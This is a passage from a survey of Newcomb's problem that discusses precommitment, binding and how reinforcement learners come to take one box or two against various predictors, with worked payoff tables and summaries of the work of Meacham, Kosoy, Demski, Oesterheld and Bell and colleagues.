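| Refuse, then two-box | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Both evidential agents refuse the contract, since they will one-box anyway. The causal agent signs it and one-boxes. It does much better than it would have without the contract, but it pays $300,000 to make a choice that the evidential agents make for free.

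The CDT column assumes that the box has a 50% chance of being full if the agent refuses. In this model, the agent doesn't know its own future acts, so it can't infer from them what the predictor will do. CDT could ignore the probability *q* of a full box when the only choice was between one box and two, but it can't ignore it when the agent is deciding how much to pay for a commitment. If signing guarantees a full box, the most a causal agent should pay is

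999,000 − 1,000,000*q*.

When *q* is 0.5, this is $499,000, so the causal agent in the example would refuse the same contract at $600,000 and take both boxes. Against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, it would average $11,000, whereas the contract would have guaranteed it $400,000. Only an agent that foresees that it will take both boxes, and concludes that the box will be empty, should be willing to pay the full $999,000.

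In another example, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. A causal agent is indifferent to looking, because it will take both boxes whatever it sees. Both evidential agents refuse to look, because they would also take both boxes after seeing the contents. At the outset, a policy-evidential agent values "look, then one-box whatever is there" at $990,000, the same as one-boxing without looking. But Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent will still want to follow later. This excludes the plan to look and then one-box, because an agent that sees a full box would prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000.

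The two forms of EDT agree in both of these examples but disagree in a medical one. The agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Seeing a doctor, who will remove any parasite, lowers the agent's utility by 4. An untreated parasite lowers it by 10, and petting a kitten raises it by 1. Neither evidential agent would pet a kitten, because petting would be evidence of having the parasite. The policy-evidential agent already counts this plan as evidence that it is healthy. It stays away from the doctor because it values staying away at about −3.5 and going at −4. The action-evidential agent hasn't yet counted that evidence, so it values staying away at about −4.3 and goes to the doctor. A CDT agent would see the doctor and pet kittens.

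Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get. They conclude that neither CDT nor EDT is satisfactory, since CDT does worse in the Newcomb examples and EDT does worse in the parasite examples.

### Binding and willpower

Much of the philosophical discussion of precommitment, or *binding*, goes back to *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), which sets out six puzzles in which agents face infinitely many decisions or other infinities. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) retells one of these, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she will have to leave the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

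No single piece makes the difference between a finite number and an infinite one, so if Eve regards her decisions as independent of one another, she should take each piece according to both CDT and EDT. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself beforehand to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and keep her place in the garden. Arntzenius and colleagues do not blame her decision rule for this, and Meacham quotes them as saying that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind."

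Meacham distinguishes two ways to understand this ability. An agent might have additional acts available, such as handing the choice of boxes to a machine, each of which leads directly to the outcome of some plan. Or it might have enough willpower to carry out any plan it makes. He argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean additional acts, because willpower would make no difference to an agent that always follows CDT. Carrying out a plan to one-box after the prediction was fixed would violate CDT at that point.

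Schwarz also thinks that a bound agent makes no decision when it reaches the boxes, because by binding itself it turned its later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. He thinks a rational agent can't decide to one-box, though it might end up one-boxing. Under the penalty contract, by contrast, the agent still decides at the boxes, and CDT recommends one-boxing there as long as the penalty exceeds $1,000.

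In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) defend one-boxing on the grounds that a rational person's intentions have to be coherent over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through to be effective. This suggests that an agent can't sincerely decide on one box in the morning while planning to take both in the afternoon. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still say that the agent should change its mind in the afternoon if it can, because the intention has already had whatever effect it was going to have on the predictor.

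### Whether being unable to bind excuses a decision rule

Arntzenius and colleagues' defence of Eve suggests a general principle, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle. It holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. This seems to help CDT, because a causal agent that knows about the game in advance ends up poor only if it can't bind itself.

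Meacham shows that the Binding Principle helps EDT more than CDT. Suppose the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. No commitment the agent makes can influence the prediction, so a causal agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 even if it can bind itself perfectly, and the principle doesn't excuse this result.

The appeal to commitment does work as a defense of EDT in the cases where its followers end up poor. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent takes both, the predictor foresees this, and the agent usually gets only $1,000. But an evidential agent that can bind itself will commit to one box before it sees the contents. It will do so even if the prediction was made long ago, because it regards its commitment as evidence that the box is full.

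Meacham reports another case, from Frank Arntzenius, in which an agent bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose that bet. A causal agent ignores this and bets on the Yankees, gaining $7 on average over the ten games. An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, because it would rather win $2 than $1 if told it will win, and rather lose $1 than $2 if told it will lose. It loses $7 on average. If it could bind itself before hearing the predictions, it would bet on the Yankees every time.

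The same excuse applies to Wells's repeated game with the cheque and the invoice. An evidential agent that could bind itself to take the box for free would not need to spend $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. If the Binding Principle is right, these cases do not count against EDT, but Newcomb's problem still counts against CDT when the prediction is early enough.

Meacham himself rejects the principle. An agent that can bind itself faces a different problem, with more acts to choose from, and he doesn't see why a theory's success there should excuse a bad result in the original. Being omniscient would also help an agent, but nobody thinks this excuses a theory that gives bad advice to everyone else.

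He accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result is not a fault in any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. But this doesn't protect CDT or EDT in the apple case, because some rules do avoid the bad result. Meacham constructs one, called *cohesive decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do at the outset, judged by its initial beliefs and values. The agent doesn't need a contract or unusual willpower. It also doesn't have to ignore what it has learned, since the best initial plan can specify different acts depending on what the agent learns.

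The rule also has awkward results. Meacham notes that its evidential version recommends one-boxing even when the agent can see what is in both boxes. He also describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Judged from the outset, the best plan is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she believes she will probably drink.

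### Committing before hearing of the game

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the game only after the prediction is made. A causal agent could still have prepared by adopting a general policy of one-boxing in any such game. Schwarz calls this *pre-emptive binding* and says that Spohn endorses it. In a dialogue that accompanies *Can you control the past*, Alice and Bob, two firm believers in CDT, agree that two-boxing is right for someone who faces the problem unexpectedly. But once they have discussed it, they can no longer be surprised by it, so they have to consider what to commit to.

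In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion: Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box* (2011), Spohn enlarges the causal model of the problem to include the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause its act. The predictor responds to this state of mind, so the state is a common cause of the act and the prediction. An agent that can reflect on which state to be in therefore has a causal reason to prefer one that leads to one-boxing. Because a cause must come before its effect, the argument is strongest for an agent that settled its attitude to such games before the predictor examined it, and much weaker for one that first considers the matter with the boxes in front of it.

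Schwarz objects that committing in advance might not benefit the agent. In his game Newcomb's Revenge, which has the same two boxes, a demon has worked out what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem. The demon leaves the opaque box empty if the agent would one-box in the original problem, and puts $1,000,000 in it if the agent would two-box. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. Agents committed to one-boxing in the original problem then leave with $1,000, while committed two-boxers leave with $1,001,000.

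Whether to commit in advance then depends on which game is more likely. Suppose an agent will play exactly one of the two games against a perfect predictor, and will play Newcomb's with probability *r*. Committing to one-boxing gains $999,000 in Newcomb's game and loses $1,000,000 in Revenge, so it is worth doing when *r* exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. Schwarz thinks we have no idea which game we are more likely to meet.

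A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people face situations like Newcomb's all the time, whenever someone judges their character before deciding whether to trust them, whereas demons who punish the trustworthy are rare. This seems right about ordinary life, and if so, *r* is well above a half. Schwarz answers that such situations may resemble Newcomb's problem only if we assume that people care about nothing but money or time in prison. Real people also care about their integrity, their reputation and the other person, and these concerns can give them reason to be trustworthy without changing decision theory.

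### Predictions made before the agent rewrites itself

A computer program that can edit its own code can commit especially thoroughly by replacing its decision rule. If it follows CDT and expects to meet predictors, it will replace CDT with a rule that one-boxes only when the prediction is based on the program's state after the rewrite. This is because it uses CDT to choose the new rule, and so counts only the predictions that the rewrite can affect.

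Suppose the program will play ten rounds against a perfect predictor. Four of the predictions use a scan made before the rewriting, and the other six use a scan made afterwards. The program knows which scan each prediction uses.

| Program | Four rounds using the earlier scan | Six rounds using the later scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never commits | $4,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Rewrites itself by CDT | $4,000 | $6,000,000 | $6,004,000 |
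| Has always one-boxed | $4,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

Even if the predictor foresaw from the earlier scan that the program would rewrite itself, it would also have foreseen that the new rule takes both boxes in those four rounds. The four boxes were already empty by the time the program could act, so from the causal point of view, one-boxing would only give up $4,000. The rewritten program therefore ends up $3,996,000 behind one that had always one-boxed, and CDT offers no way to make up the difference.

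If the program can't tell which scan a round uses, it should commit to one-boxing in more rounds. One-boxing costs $1,000 but gains $1,000,000 if the prediction uses the later scan, so the program should commit to it whenever the chance of a later scan exceeds one in a thousand. A program that can't tell the ten rounds apart should therefore one-box in all of them. The perfect predictor foresees this from the earlier scan as well, so all ten boxes are full and the program collects $10,000,000. That is $3,996,000 more than it would get if it knew which predictions it could influence. The program receives this extra money even though CDT doesn't count any of it as an effect of the rewriting.

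### An agent that discounts steeply

An agent may also have a chance to commit when the rounds are linked. Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski, who study the theory of learning agents, have debated the case of an agent too impatient to one-box against a history-based predictor. Demski pointed out that this agent two-boxes in every encounter, yet wishes it were an agent that predictably one-boxes, and would bind itself to one-box next time if it could. He thought this might be a failure that the agent has reason to regret.

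Kosoy replied that the agent should two-box because it cares more about the present round than about later ones. If it can make a commitment that the predictor will see, it should take both boxes now and commit to taking only one next time.

With the smaller payoffs of 10 and 5, a discount factor of 0.4 is too low for one-boxing to be worthwhile against a copying predictor. If the box is full in round 1, always two-boxing is worth 18.3 and always one-boxing is worth 16.7. If the predictor responds to commitments, an agent that takes both boxes in round 1 but visibly binds itself to one-box from round 2 onwards gets 15 + 0.4 × 16.7, or about 21.7. Against the copying predictor, the agent gives up the 5 a round before it gets the full box in return, so it discounts the reward. When the predictor responds to a commitment, the agent gets the full box in the same round that it gives up the 5,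 so the discount factor no longer affects whether one-boxing is worthwhile.

Demski compared the agent's position to *hyperbolic discounting*, in which preferences reverse as rewards come closer. For example, someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose the $100 once the 30 days have passed. He said that one could call steep discounting a mistake of this kind, but he suspected that the real problem was something else. The calculation supports his suspicion, because an agent with a constant discount factor never changes how it ranks one dated reward against another. It wants to break its commitment in round 2 only because the box is full by then and CDT holds the contents fixed, so a perfectly patient causal agent would be tempted in the same way.

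Kosoy answered that, without a commitment, the two-boxer has nothing to regret, because its total is higher than that of any agent that one-boxes in some rounds. This is correct against a copying predictor, since one-boxing once loses 5 now and gains only 4 later, in present value. Demski agreed, provided the predictor's first forecast is random or fixed in advance.

He then supposed that the predictor has the agent's source code and time to think before round 1, so that it is probably right from the start. Always one-boxing is still worth 16.7 to the impatient agent, but always two-boxing is now worth only 8.3, because the opaque box is empty in round 1 too. An agent disposed to one-box does better even in round 1, so a two-boxer can't defend its choice by saying that it cares mostly about the present.

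Kosoy doubted that this case made sense as Demski had described it, with an agent that has far more computing power than the predictor. Such an agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite, so the predictor couldn't be reliably right. Demski answered that the agent could do this but had no reason to. Kosoy also asked how the agent could know that the predictor gets the first round right. The agent would have to learn this from experience, perhaps by meeting many predictors in turn, and it would then come to believe that one-boxing causes the box to be full.

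Demski replied that deliberation takes time. An agent can settle on one-boxing early in its thinking, while a slower predictor can still follow, and then keep thinking about other things. It could learn to do this by practising on smaller problems. Kosoy found this reasonable and described a version in which the predictor simulates the agent, but succeeds only if the agent runs no program too computationally demanding for the predictor to copy. The agent can then learn that the predictor cooperates if the agent limits its computation and cooperates too.

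They came close to agreement on the individual cases. Two-boxing is correct for an agent that steeply discounts the future if the predictor uses only past choices. It is harder to defend if the predictor can also respond to the agent's code or to how it deliberates, because the agent then loses money in the round it cares about most. Kosoy was less interested in impatient agents anyway, because an agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn and has little reason to spend that time if it hardly values the future.

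### Commitments that expire

An agent that can bind itself faces a further problem if it is still learning. Kosoy suggested that a learning agent should be able to precommit, partly because it could then observe how predictors respond. Demski worried that the agent would make foolish commitments before it knew enough about the world, and be stuck with them forever. Kosoy's solution was to make commitments expire after a finite time.

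An expiry date limits the loss from a mistaken commitment. If an agent binds itself to one-box for ten rounds and the predictor turns out to ignore commitments, the agent loses $10,000. A permanent commitment would cost it $1,000 a round for as long as it played. Kosoy acknowledged that expiry doesn't protect an agent from traps, meaning acts that do permanent harm, but she regarded these as a separate problem.

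Demski thought that expiring commitments would work in most cases, but not in *commitment races*. When several agents can bind themselves, each may want to commit first so that the others have to adapt. This rewards committing early, when an agent has had the least time to think. He was also uneasy about choosing an arbitrary expiry date, and Kosoy suggested that the agent might be able to choose any finite period for itself as it went along. A contributor to the discussion of *Can you control the past* makes a simpler proposal, to set aside time now to think through hypothetical cases and decide which commitments to make before they arise.

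It is hard to say how much time to set aside. Demski described a similar trade-off for agents that think for a while and then choose a policy. The longer such an agent thinks, the better its policy is likely to be, but the longer it goes without one. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor that responds to commitments, each round that a causal agent plays before committing costs it $999,000.

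## The view that learning agents come to take one box

Most advice about Newcomb's problem assumes the agent already knows that the predictor fills the box for one-boxers and how often its forecasts are right. Kosoy argues that an agent would have to learn how the predictor behaves by playing many times, and that an agent that learned this way would take one box.

### Learning what the predictor does

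Decision theorists usually take the agent's model of the world as given, often as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and argue about which act the agent should then choose. Kosoy objects to taking the model as given, because she thinks a model means something only if it comes with a method for learning models of that kind.

Kosoy's main example is Newcomb's problem. Realistic agents have to learn everything they know, and learning normally takes a series of observations, so she considers a game in which the agent meets the predictor repeatedly. A reinforcement learner earns more in rounds where it one-boxes, so it learns to one-box. Kosoy's explanation is that the learner infers causation from its rewards, not from the physics of boxes. It has seen the money follow one-boxing many times, so in its model, taking one box makes the money appear. CDT applied to that model recommends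 one-boxing. This is why the learner can one-box even though it estimates what each act will bring and so looks like a follower of CDT.

A two-boxer can agree that people learn about the predictor from repeated rounds and still deny that the agent itself must have played before. Neal says an outside observer could establish the predictor's accuracy from past episodes, and he assumes that participants have enough evidence about the setup to ignore the possibility that they are wrong. Someone could study thousands of earlier players, find that the predictor was right 90% of the time with one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and then play once. She could also have watched assistants seal the box before each player chose. Kosoy's learner has only its own acts and rewards to learn from, which is a large part of why it reaches a different conclusion.

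### Predictors that learn and predictors that only read code

Demski asked Kosoy what her agent would do against a predictor much slower than itself. He worried that the agent might never settle on one-boxing or two-boxing, because whichever it was doing, it would be drawn to the hypothesis that the other pays better. Kosoy answered that the outcome depends on what the predictor uses.

If the predictor is history-based, meaning that it learns from the agent's past choices, the agent converges to one-boxing. A slow predictor of this kind is simple enough to be among the hypotheses the agent considers, so the agent can discover that one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box. This belief is true even in the two-boxer's sense of "causes".

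If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent converges to two-boxing. Suppose the analysis leads the predictor to fill the box in 70% of rounds, whatever the agent does. With the smaller payoffs of 10 and 5, the agent will find that one-boxing brings 7 on average and two-boxing brings 12. Kosoy once joked about an extreme case, a "predictor" whose code is a single line that makes it defect, with a comment claiming that it defects only because it knows the other player will. An agent gains nothing by cooperating with that program, because it defects whatever the agent does.

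A predictor that reads the agent's code can still respond to the agent's acts. Kosoy expects an agent to learn to one-box against a predictor that can replay the program's random draws and so match each choice. She thinks a predictor that responds only to the agent's probabilities is harder to learn about, because the agent has trouble discovering that dependence from its observations.

Kosoy originally claimed that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing, but this is too broad for history-based predictors. Suppose a value-based learner with a discount factor of 0 faces the copying predictor and currently one-boxes in 95% of rounds. The box is full 95% of the time, but each choice affects only the next round's box. One-boxing therefore averages 9.5 and two-boxing averages 14.5, so the learner switches to two-boxing. The box is then nearly always empty, but two-boxing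 still averages 5 more than one-boxing.

The learner here comes to one-box only if its discount factor is above 0.5 and it keeps separate estimates for rounds that follow one-boxing and rounds that follow two-boxing. With a discount factor of 0.9, and leaving exploration aside, its estimates settle at 100 for one-boxing and 96 for two-boxing when the box is full, and at 90 and 86 when it is empty. When Kosoy says that an agent converges to an act, she means as its discount factor approaches 1.

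### The accuracy at which one-boxing pays

Even a learner that cares only about the present round can learn to one-box if the predictor matches its acts. Let *M* be the amount in a full opaque box, *T* the amount in the transparent box and *a* the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing brings *aM* on average and two-boxing brings (1 − *a*)*M* + *T*, so one-boxing does better when

*a* > (1 + *T*/*M*)/2.

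This gives the same thresholds as EDT does in a single play, 0.5005 with the standard payoffs and 0.75 with the smaller ones, although the learner never calculates a conditional probability.

At an accuracy of 0.9 with the smaller payoffs, one-boxing brings 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 9. Two-boxing brings 5 nine times out of ten and otherwise 15, for an average of 6. Suppose a learner has two-boxed long enough that its estimate for two-boxing is about 6, while its estimate for one-boxing is still 0. Its learning rate is 0.1, and it explores one round in twenty. The table shows how its estimate for one-boxing rises on average.

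| Times the learner has one-boxed | Average estimate for one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 7.9 |
| 40 | 8.9 |

One-boxing overtakes two-boxing the eleventh time the learner tries it. This takes about 220 rounds, because until then the learner one-boxes only when it explores. After that it one-boxes in nineteen rounds out of twenty, so the next 29 attempts take about 31 rounds.

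An individual learner's estimates are less steady than these averages. If its estimate for one-boxing is 9 and it then finds four empty boxes in a row, which happens in one of every 10,000 runs of four, the estimate falls to 5.9. The learner goes back to two-boxing until it next explores, and a single full box then raises the estimate to 6.3. A learner with a constant learning rate can relapse at any time, but rarely does. If it instead averages all the rewards it has received for each act, a relapse becomes less and less likely.

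The averages of 9 and 6 stay the same however often the learner one-boxes. With a policy-based predictor, they would change with the learner's policy. Bell and colleagues show that in that case a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy.

### A simulated repair robot

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. In their scenario, two oil wells on the sea floor are leaking. A robot and a human in a small submarine must each decide whether to repair one of them, and they can't communicate. The robot's payoffs depend on its own choice and on a prediction of the human's.

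| | Forecast: human repairs | Forecast: human does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Robot repairs | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Robot does not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

Repairing corresponds to one-boxing. If we add 4,000 to every number and divide by 200, we get 10 and 0 in the first row and 15 and 5 in the second. These are the same as the smaller payoffs, so the threshold should be 0.75.

Meyer and colleagues tested two value-based learners and, for comparison, an agent that calculated expected utilities directly. One learner used SARSA, a common method that adds the discounted estimate of the next act to each reward. The other averaged its payoffs. They ran each agent for 10,000 steps and averaged the results over 50 runs. The SARSA learner had a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of choosing at random. It learned not to repair when accuracy was close to zero and to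 repair when accuracy was very high. Near 0.75, it chose more or less at random. The averaging learner came even closer to the expected-utility solution. The discount factor probably had little effect on the accuracy at which the SARSA learner switched, because it adds about the same amount to the estimates for both acts.

The switch near 0.75 depends on how the simulator calculates the robot's payoff. In Meyer and colleagues' formulas, the human is likely to repair if the robot repairs and unlikely to if it doesn't. The payoff therefore depends on the act the robot actually takes, as it would with an action-matching predictor, and the learners discovered this dependence. Meyer and colleagues sometimes describe the probability they vary as a fixed chance that the human will cooperate. But if the human repaired with the same probability whatever the robot did, not repairing would be better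 by 1,000 at every probability, and the learner would have no reason to switch.

A second experiment in the same work, a prisoner's dilemma between two robots, lacked this tie. Learners that received only their own payoffs learned not to repair. When each received the sum of both robots' payoffs, they learned to repair. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learners find the choice with the highest expected utility. All of these results fit that conclusion, but the simulator's rules determine which choice that is.

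### Doing what has worked before

The averaging learner repeats whatever has brought good results in similar situations, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, points out that an agent can follow this rule without knowing what would have happened if it had acted differently, which it cannot learn from experience. He shows that following the law of effect in a series of Newcomb-like problems amounts to following EDT, and calls the result trivial to prove. The agent's average reward in the rounds where it one-boxed estimates its expected reward given that it one-boxes, and EDT ranks acts by this expected reward.

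Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, build a formal theory on a similar idea. In each round, their agent chooses an act and estimates its reward. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. The agent also considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the act it recommends. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if, over these tests, the total shortfall from the promised rewards keeps growing.

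Suppose the predictor is never wrong and one hypothesis consists of the advice to take one box and a promise of $1 million. The promise holds in every test, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. After that, the agent's estimate is at least $1 million, and since it can't keep overestimating, its average reward must approach at least that amount. Two-boxing brings only $1,000, so the agent must come to one-box in nearly every round. The theory concerns only the reward in the current round, so the agent doesn't one-box to get fuller boxes later. The result puts no limit on how long the agent takes to learn.

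The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues uses only the rewards the agent actually receives. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that a learner that also considers the reward it missed can reach the opposite conclusion. If the learner sees the contents of the box after each round and updates its estimates for both acts, two-boxing looks better by 5 every time, even against a perfect predictor. Against a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9, this learner ends up averaging about 6 a round instead of 9.

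Doing what has worked also loses the agent money in a problem called XOR blackmail. An honest predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000 when exactly one of two things is true: the agent's house has termites, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Termites cause $1,000,000 of damage and turn up in 1% of rounds, whatever the agent does. When the agent gets a letter, it never finds termites if it pays and always finds them if it refuses. A learner that compares its results after receiving letters will therefore learn to pay, as EDT recommends. But an agent that always pays loses $10,990 a round on average, while one that always refuses loses $10,000.

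Kosoy believes that a more sophisticated learner could one-box in Newcomb's problem and also refuse the blackmail. It would use *incomplete models*, hypotheses that predict some things and leave others open, and judge each by the payoff it guarantees. The hypothesis "Termites come in 1% of rounds regardless" guarantees that an agent that refuses to pay will lose no more than $10,000 per round on average. The hypothesis "If I pay, there will be no termites" fits everything the agent has seen, but it doesn't predict whether a letter will come, so it can't rule out a loss of $1,000,000. The agent therefore relies on the first hypothesis and refuses to pay.

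This approach later developed into infra-Bayesianism, which Aryal and colleagues have implemented in a small program. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 if full and the transparent box holds 1, so the threshold for the predictor's accuracy is 0.55. The program one-boxed above this threshold and two-boxed below it. However, they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn, and the experiment doesn't test Kosoy's claim about learning.

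Selection can favour one-boxing even if no individual learns anything. Albert and Heiner's *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (2001) models predictors who are randomly paired with two types of player and can see each player's type. "Backtrackers" take their own predictability into account and one-box, while the other type ignores it and two-boxes. Albert and Heiner find that evolution favours the backtrackers.

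Suppose that predictors always recognise a player's type, and that players have offspring in proportion to their winnings. With the smaller payoffs, backtrackers earn 10 and two-boxers earn 5, so the ratio of backtrackers to two-boxers doubles every generation. If backtrackers start as 1% of the population, they are a majority after seven generations. Albert and Heiner stress that their result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. A player's type causes both the prediction and the choice, so a two-boxer can accept that one-boxers will come to dominate the population and still maintain that each one-boxer would have won more by taking both boxes.

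### When an overseer computes the reward

So far, the learner's reward has been the money in the boxes. But some agents receive their reward from an overseer who judges how well they did. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks whether the agent's decision theory or the overseer's determines how the agent behaves. He considers a single choice by an agent that already has a model of the world.

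Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the boxes hold the standard sums. If the overseer sees how much money the agent got, the overseer's views about causation make no difference, because the score reflects the money. The agent tries to maximise that score using its own decision theory, so a causal agent two-boxes and an evidential agent one-boxes.

If the overseer sees only which act the agent chose, it has to estimate how much money the agent received. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. A causal overseer who thinks the box has a 50% chance of being full scores one-boxing at 500,000 and two-boxing at 501,000. The agent then one-boxes for the evidential overseer and two-boxes for the causal one, whichever theory the agent itself follows. Even a causal agent one-boxes for the evidential overseer, because its choice causes the score.

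Once the agent has taken both boxes, a causal overseer agrees that the opaque box was probably empty and that $101,000 is the best estimate of what the agent got. But if she scores acts by her best estimates, the agent will one-box, which she considers irrational. To make it two-box, she has to give scores she regards as inaccurate.

Although Oesterheld leaves learning aside, the second case extends easily to a value-based learner. With the same predictor and boxes, it would learn to one-box if trained on the evidential overseer's scores and to two-box if trained on the causal overseer's scores. Kosoy's claim that learners one-box because one-boxing gives them the money therefore depends on their receiving the money itself or a score that tracks it. Oesterheld recommends that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to prevail have the overseer score each act before observing the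 results. He notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow down learning.

### Whether the learner is playing Newcomb's problem

A two-boxer may object that an action-matching predictor turns the game into an ordinary decision process, in which each act has a fixed chance of each reward. The learner's choice is then like a choice between two slot machines, one that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and one that pays 5 with probability 0.9 and 15 otherwise. Everyone, including causal decision theorists, prefers the first machine. On this view, a learner that one-boxes has found the machine that pays more, which has no bearing on the dispute between CDT and EDT.

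The reply is that the learner can't use its data to tell the two games apart. In one game, a predictor that is right 90% of the time fills the box or leaves it empty before the choice. In the other, a mechanism waits for the choice, then fills the box with probability 0.9 after one-boxing and 0.1 after two-boxing. If the learner one-boxes three times and then two-boxes, the probability of receiving 10, 10, 0 and 5 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0729 in both games. Given the learner's acts, every other sequence of rewards is also equally likely in both games, so further play gives no evidence for one game over the other. Exploration doesn't help, because the predictor is equally accurate about exploratory acts. A learner that one-boxes with the mechanism will therefore also one-box with the predictor, and the game with the predictor is a Newcomb problem in every round.

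The reply works for a learner that observes only its own acts and rewards. A learner that can also see whether the opaque box is full before it chooses keeps separate estimates for full and empty boxes, finds that two-boxing brings 5 more in either case, and so takes both boxes. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* notes this for a learner that sees money in both boxes. This result doesn't separate CDT from EDT, since both recommend two-boxing when the contents are visible.

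The harder case is a learner that can't see inside the box but has learned elsewhere that the contents of sealed boxes don't change. It could work out that the predictor examines it beforehand, and that its state at that time causes both the prediction and the choice. Its model would then include the common cause that two-boxers describe, so it would no longer have to conclude that one-boxing makes the money appear. It would still have a record in which one-boxing had paid better, and CDT and EDT would again differ on how it should use that record.

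## The view that learning agents come to take two boxes

A value-based learner can learn to one-box if the prediction matches the act the learner actually takes. But a policy-based predictor responds only to the learner's probabilities of taking each act. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner that never stops exploring can't settle on one-boxing against such a predictor, even though always one-boxing would earn it twice as much as always two-boxing.

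### Rewards that depend on the policy

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learner's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*. The learner is in some state, takes an act, receives a reward and moves to another state. The probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and the act. Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process*, in which these probabilities can also depend on the learner's policy. A learner that always takes an act in a given state may then get a different reward for it than a learner that rarely does.

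The definition gives every act a reward under every policy, including policies that never take that act. Two-boxing therefore has a defined reward even for a learner that always one-boxes. With the payoffs of 10 and 5, that reward is 15, because the predictor has filled the box for a one-boxer.

For any fixed probability *p* of one-boxing, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing (10*p* + 5 compared with 10*p*), but the policy of always one-boxing yields the most overall.

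Newcomb's problem conflicts with Bellman's optimality equation, a principle behind many learning methods. In a problem with a single state and a discount factor of 0, the equation requires the best policy to earn exactly as much as the best act. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy earns 10, but the best act under that policy would earn 15. A method that improves its policy by always moving towards the better act will therefore move away from the best policy.

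Suppose, for example, that a learner explores 10% of the time and currently favours one-boxing. It keeps to each policy long enough to learn accurately what both acts pay, and only then reconsiders.

| Act the learner favours | Chance of a full box | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| Two-boxing | 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

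The learner compares 9 for one-boxing with 14 for two-boxing and switches to two-boxing. Its average then falls from 9.5 to 5.5. The estimate of 14 was correct when the learner made it, but only because the learner was hardly ever two-boxing. When the learner reconsiders, it compares 1 with 6 and keeps two-boxing. It could get back to 9.5 only by returning to one-boxing, which, on all its recent evidence, pays 5 less.

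### Why a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on a ratifiable policy

Bell and colleagues call a policy π *strongly ratifiable* if every act with a positive probability under π has the highest *q*(*a* | π) of all the acts, including the ones π never takes. Here *q*(*a* | π) is the expected reward of act *a* given that the learner is following π.

In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Under that policy the opaque box is always empty, so two-boxing pays 5 and one-boxing would pay nothing. Any policy that sometimes one-boxes fails the test, because two-boxing pays 5 more under the same policy.

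Their main theorem is that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable one. The learner must become *greedy in the limit*, meaning the probability of taking an act it doesn't estimate to be best shrinks to zero. Also, if its policy converges, its estimates must converge to the acts' true expected rewards under that policy.

Accurate estimates require exploration, and greed requires less and less of it. A learner can meet both conditions by exploring more and more rarely without ever stopping. If it explores with probability 1/*t* in round *t*, it will explore about 14 times on average in its first million rounds, and it will always explore again later. With a probability of 1/*t*², it would explore fewer than two times on average over all rounds, and would eventually stop.

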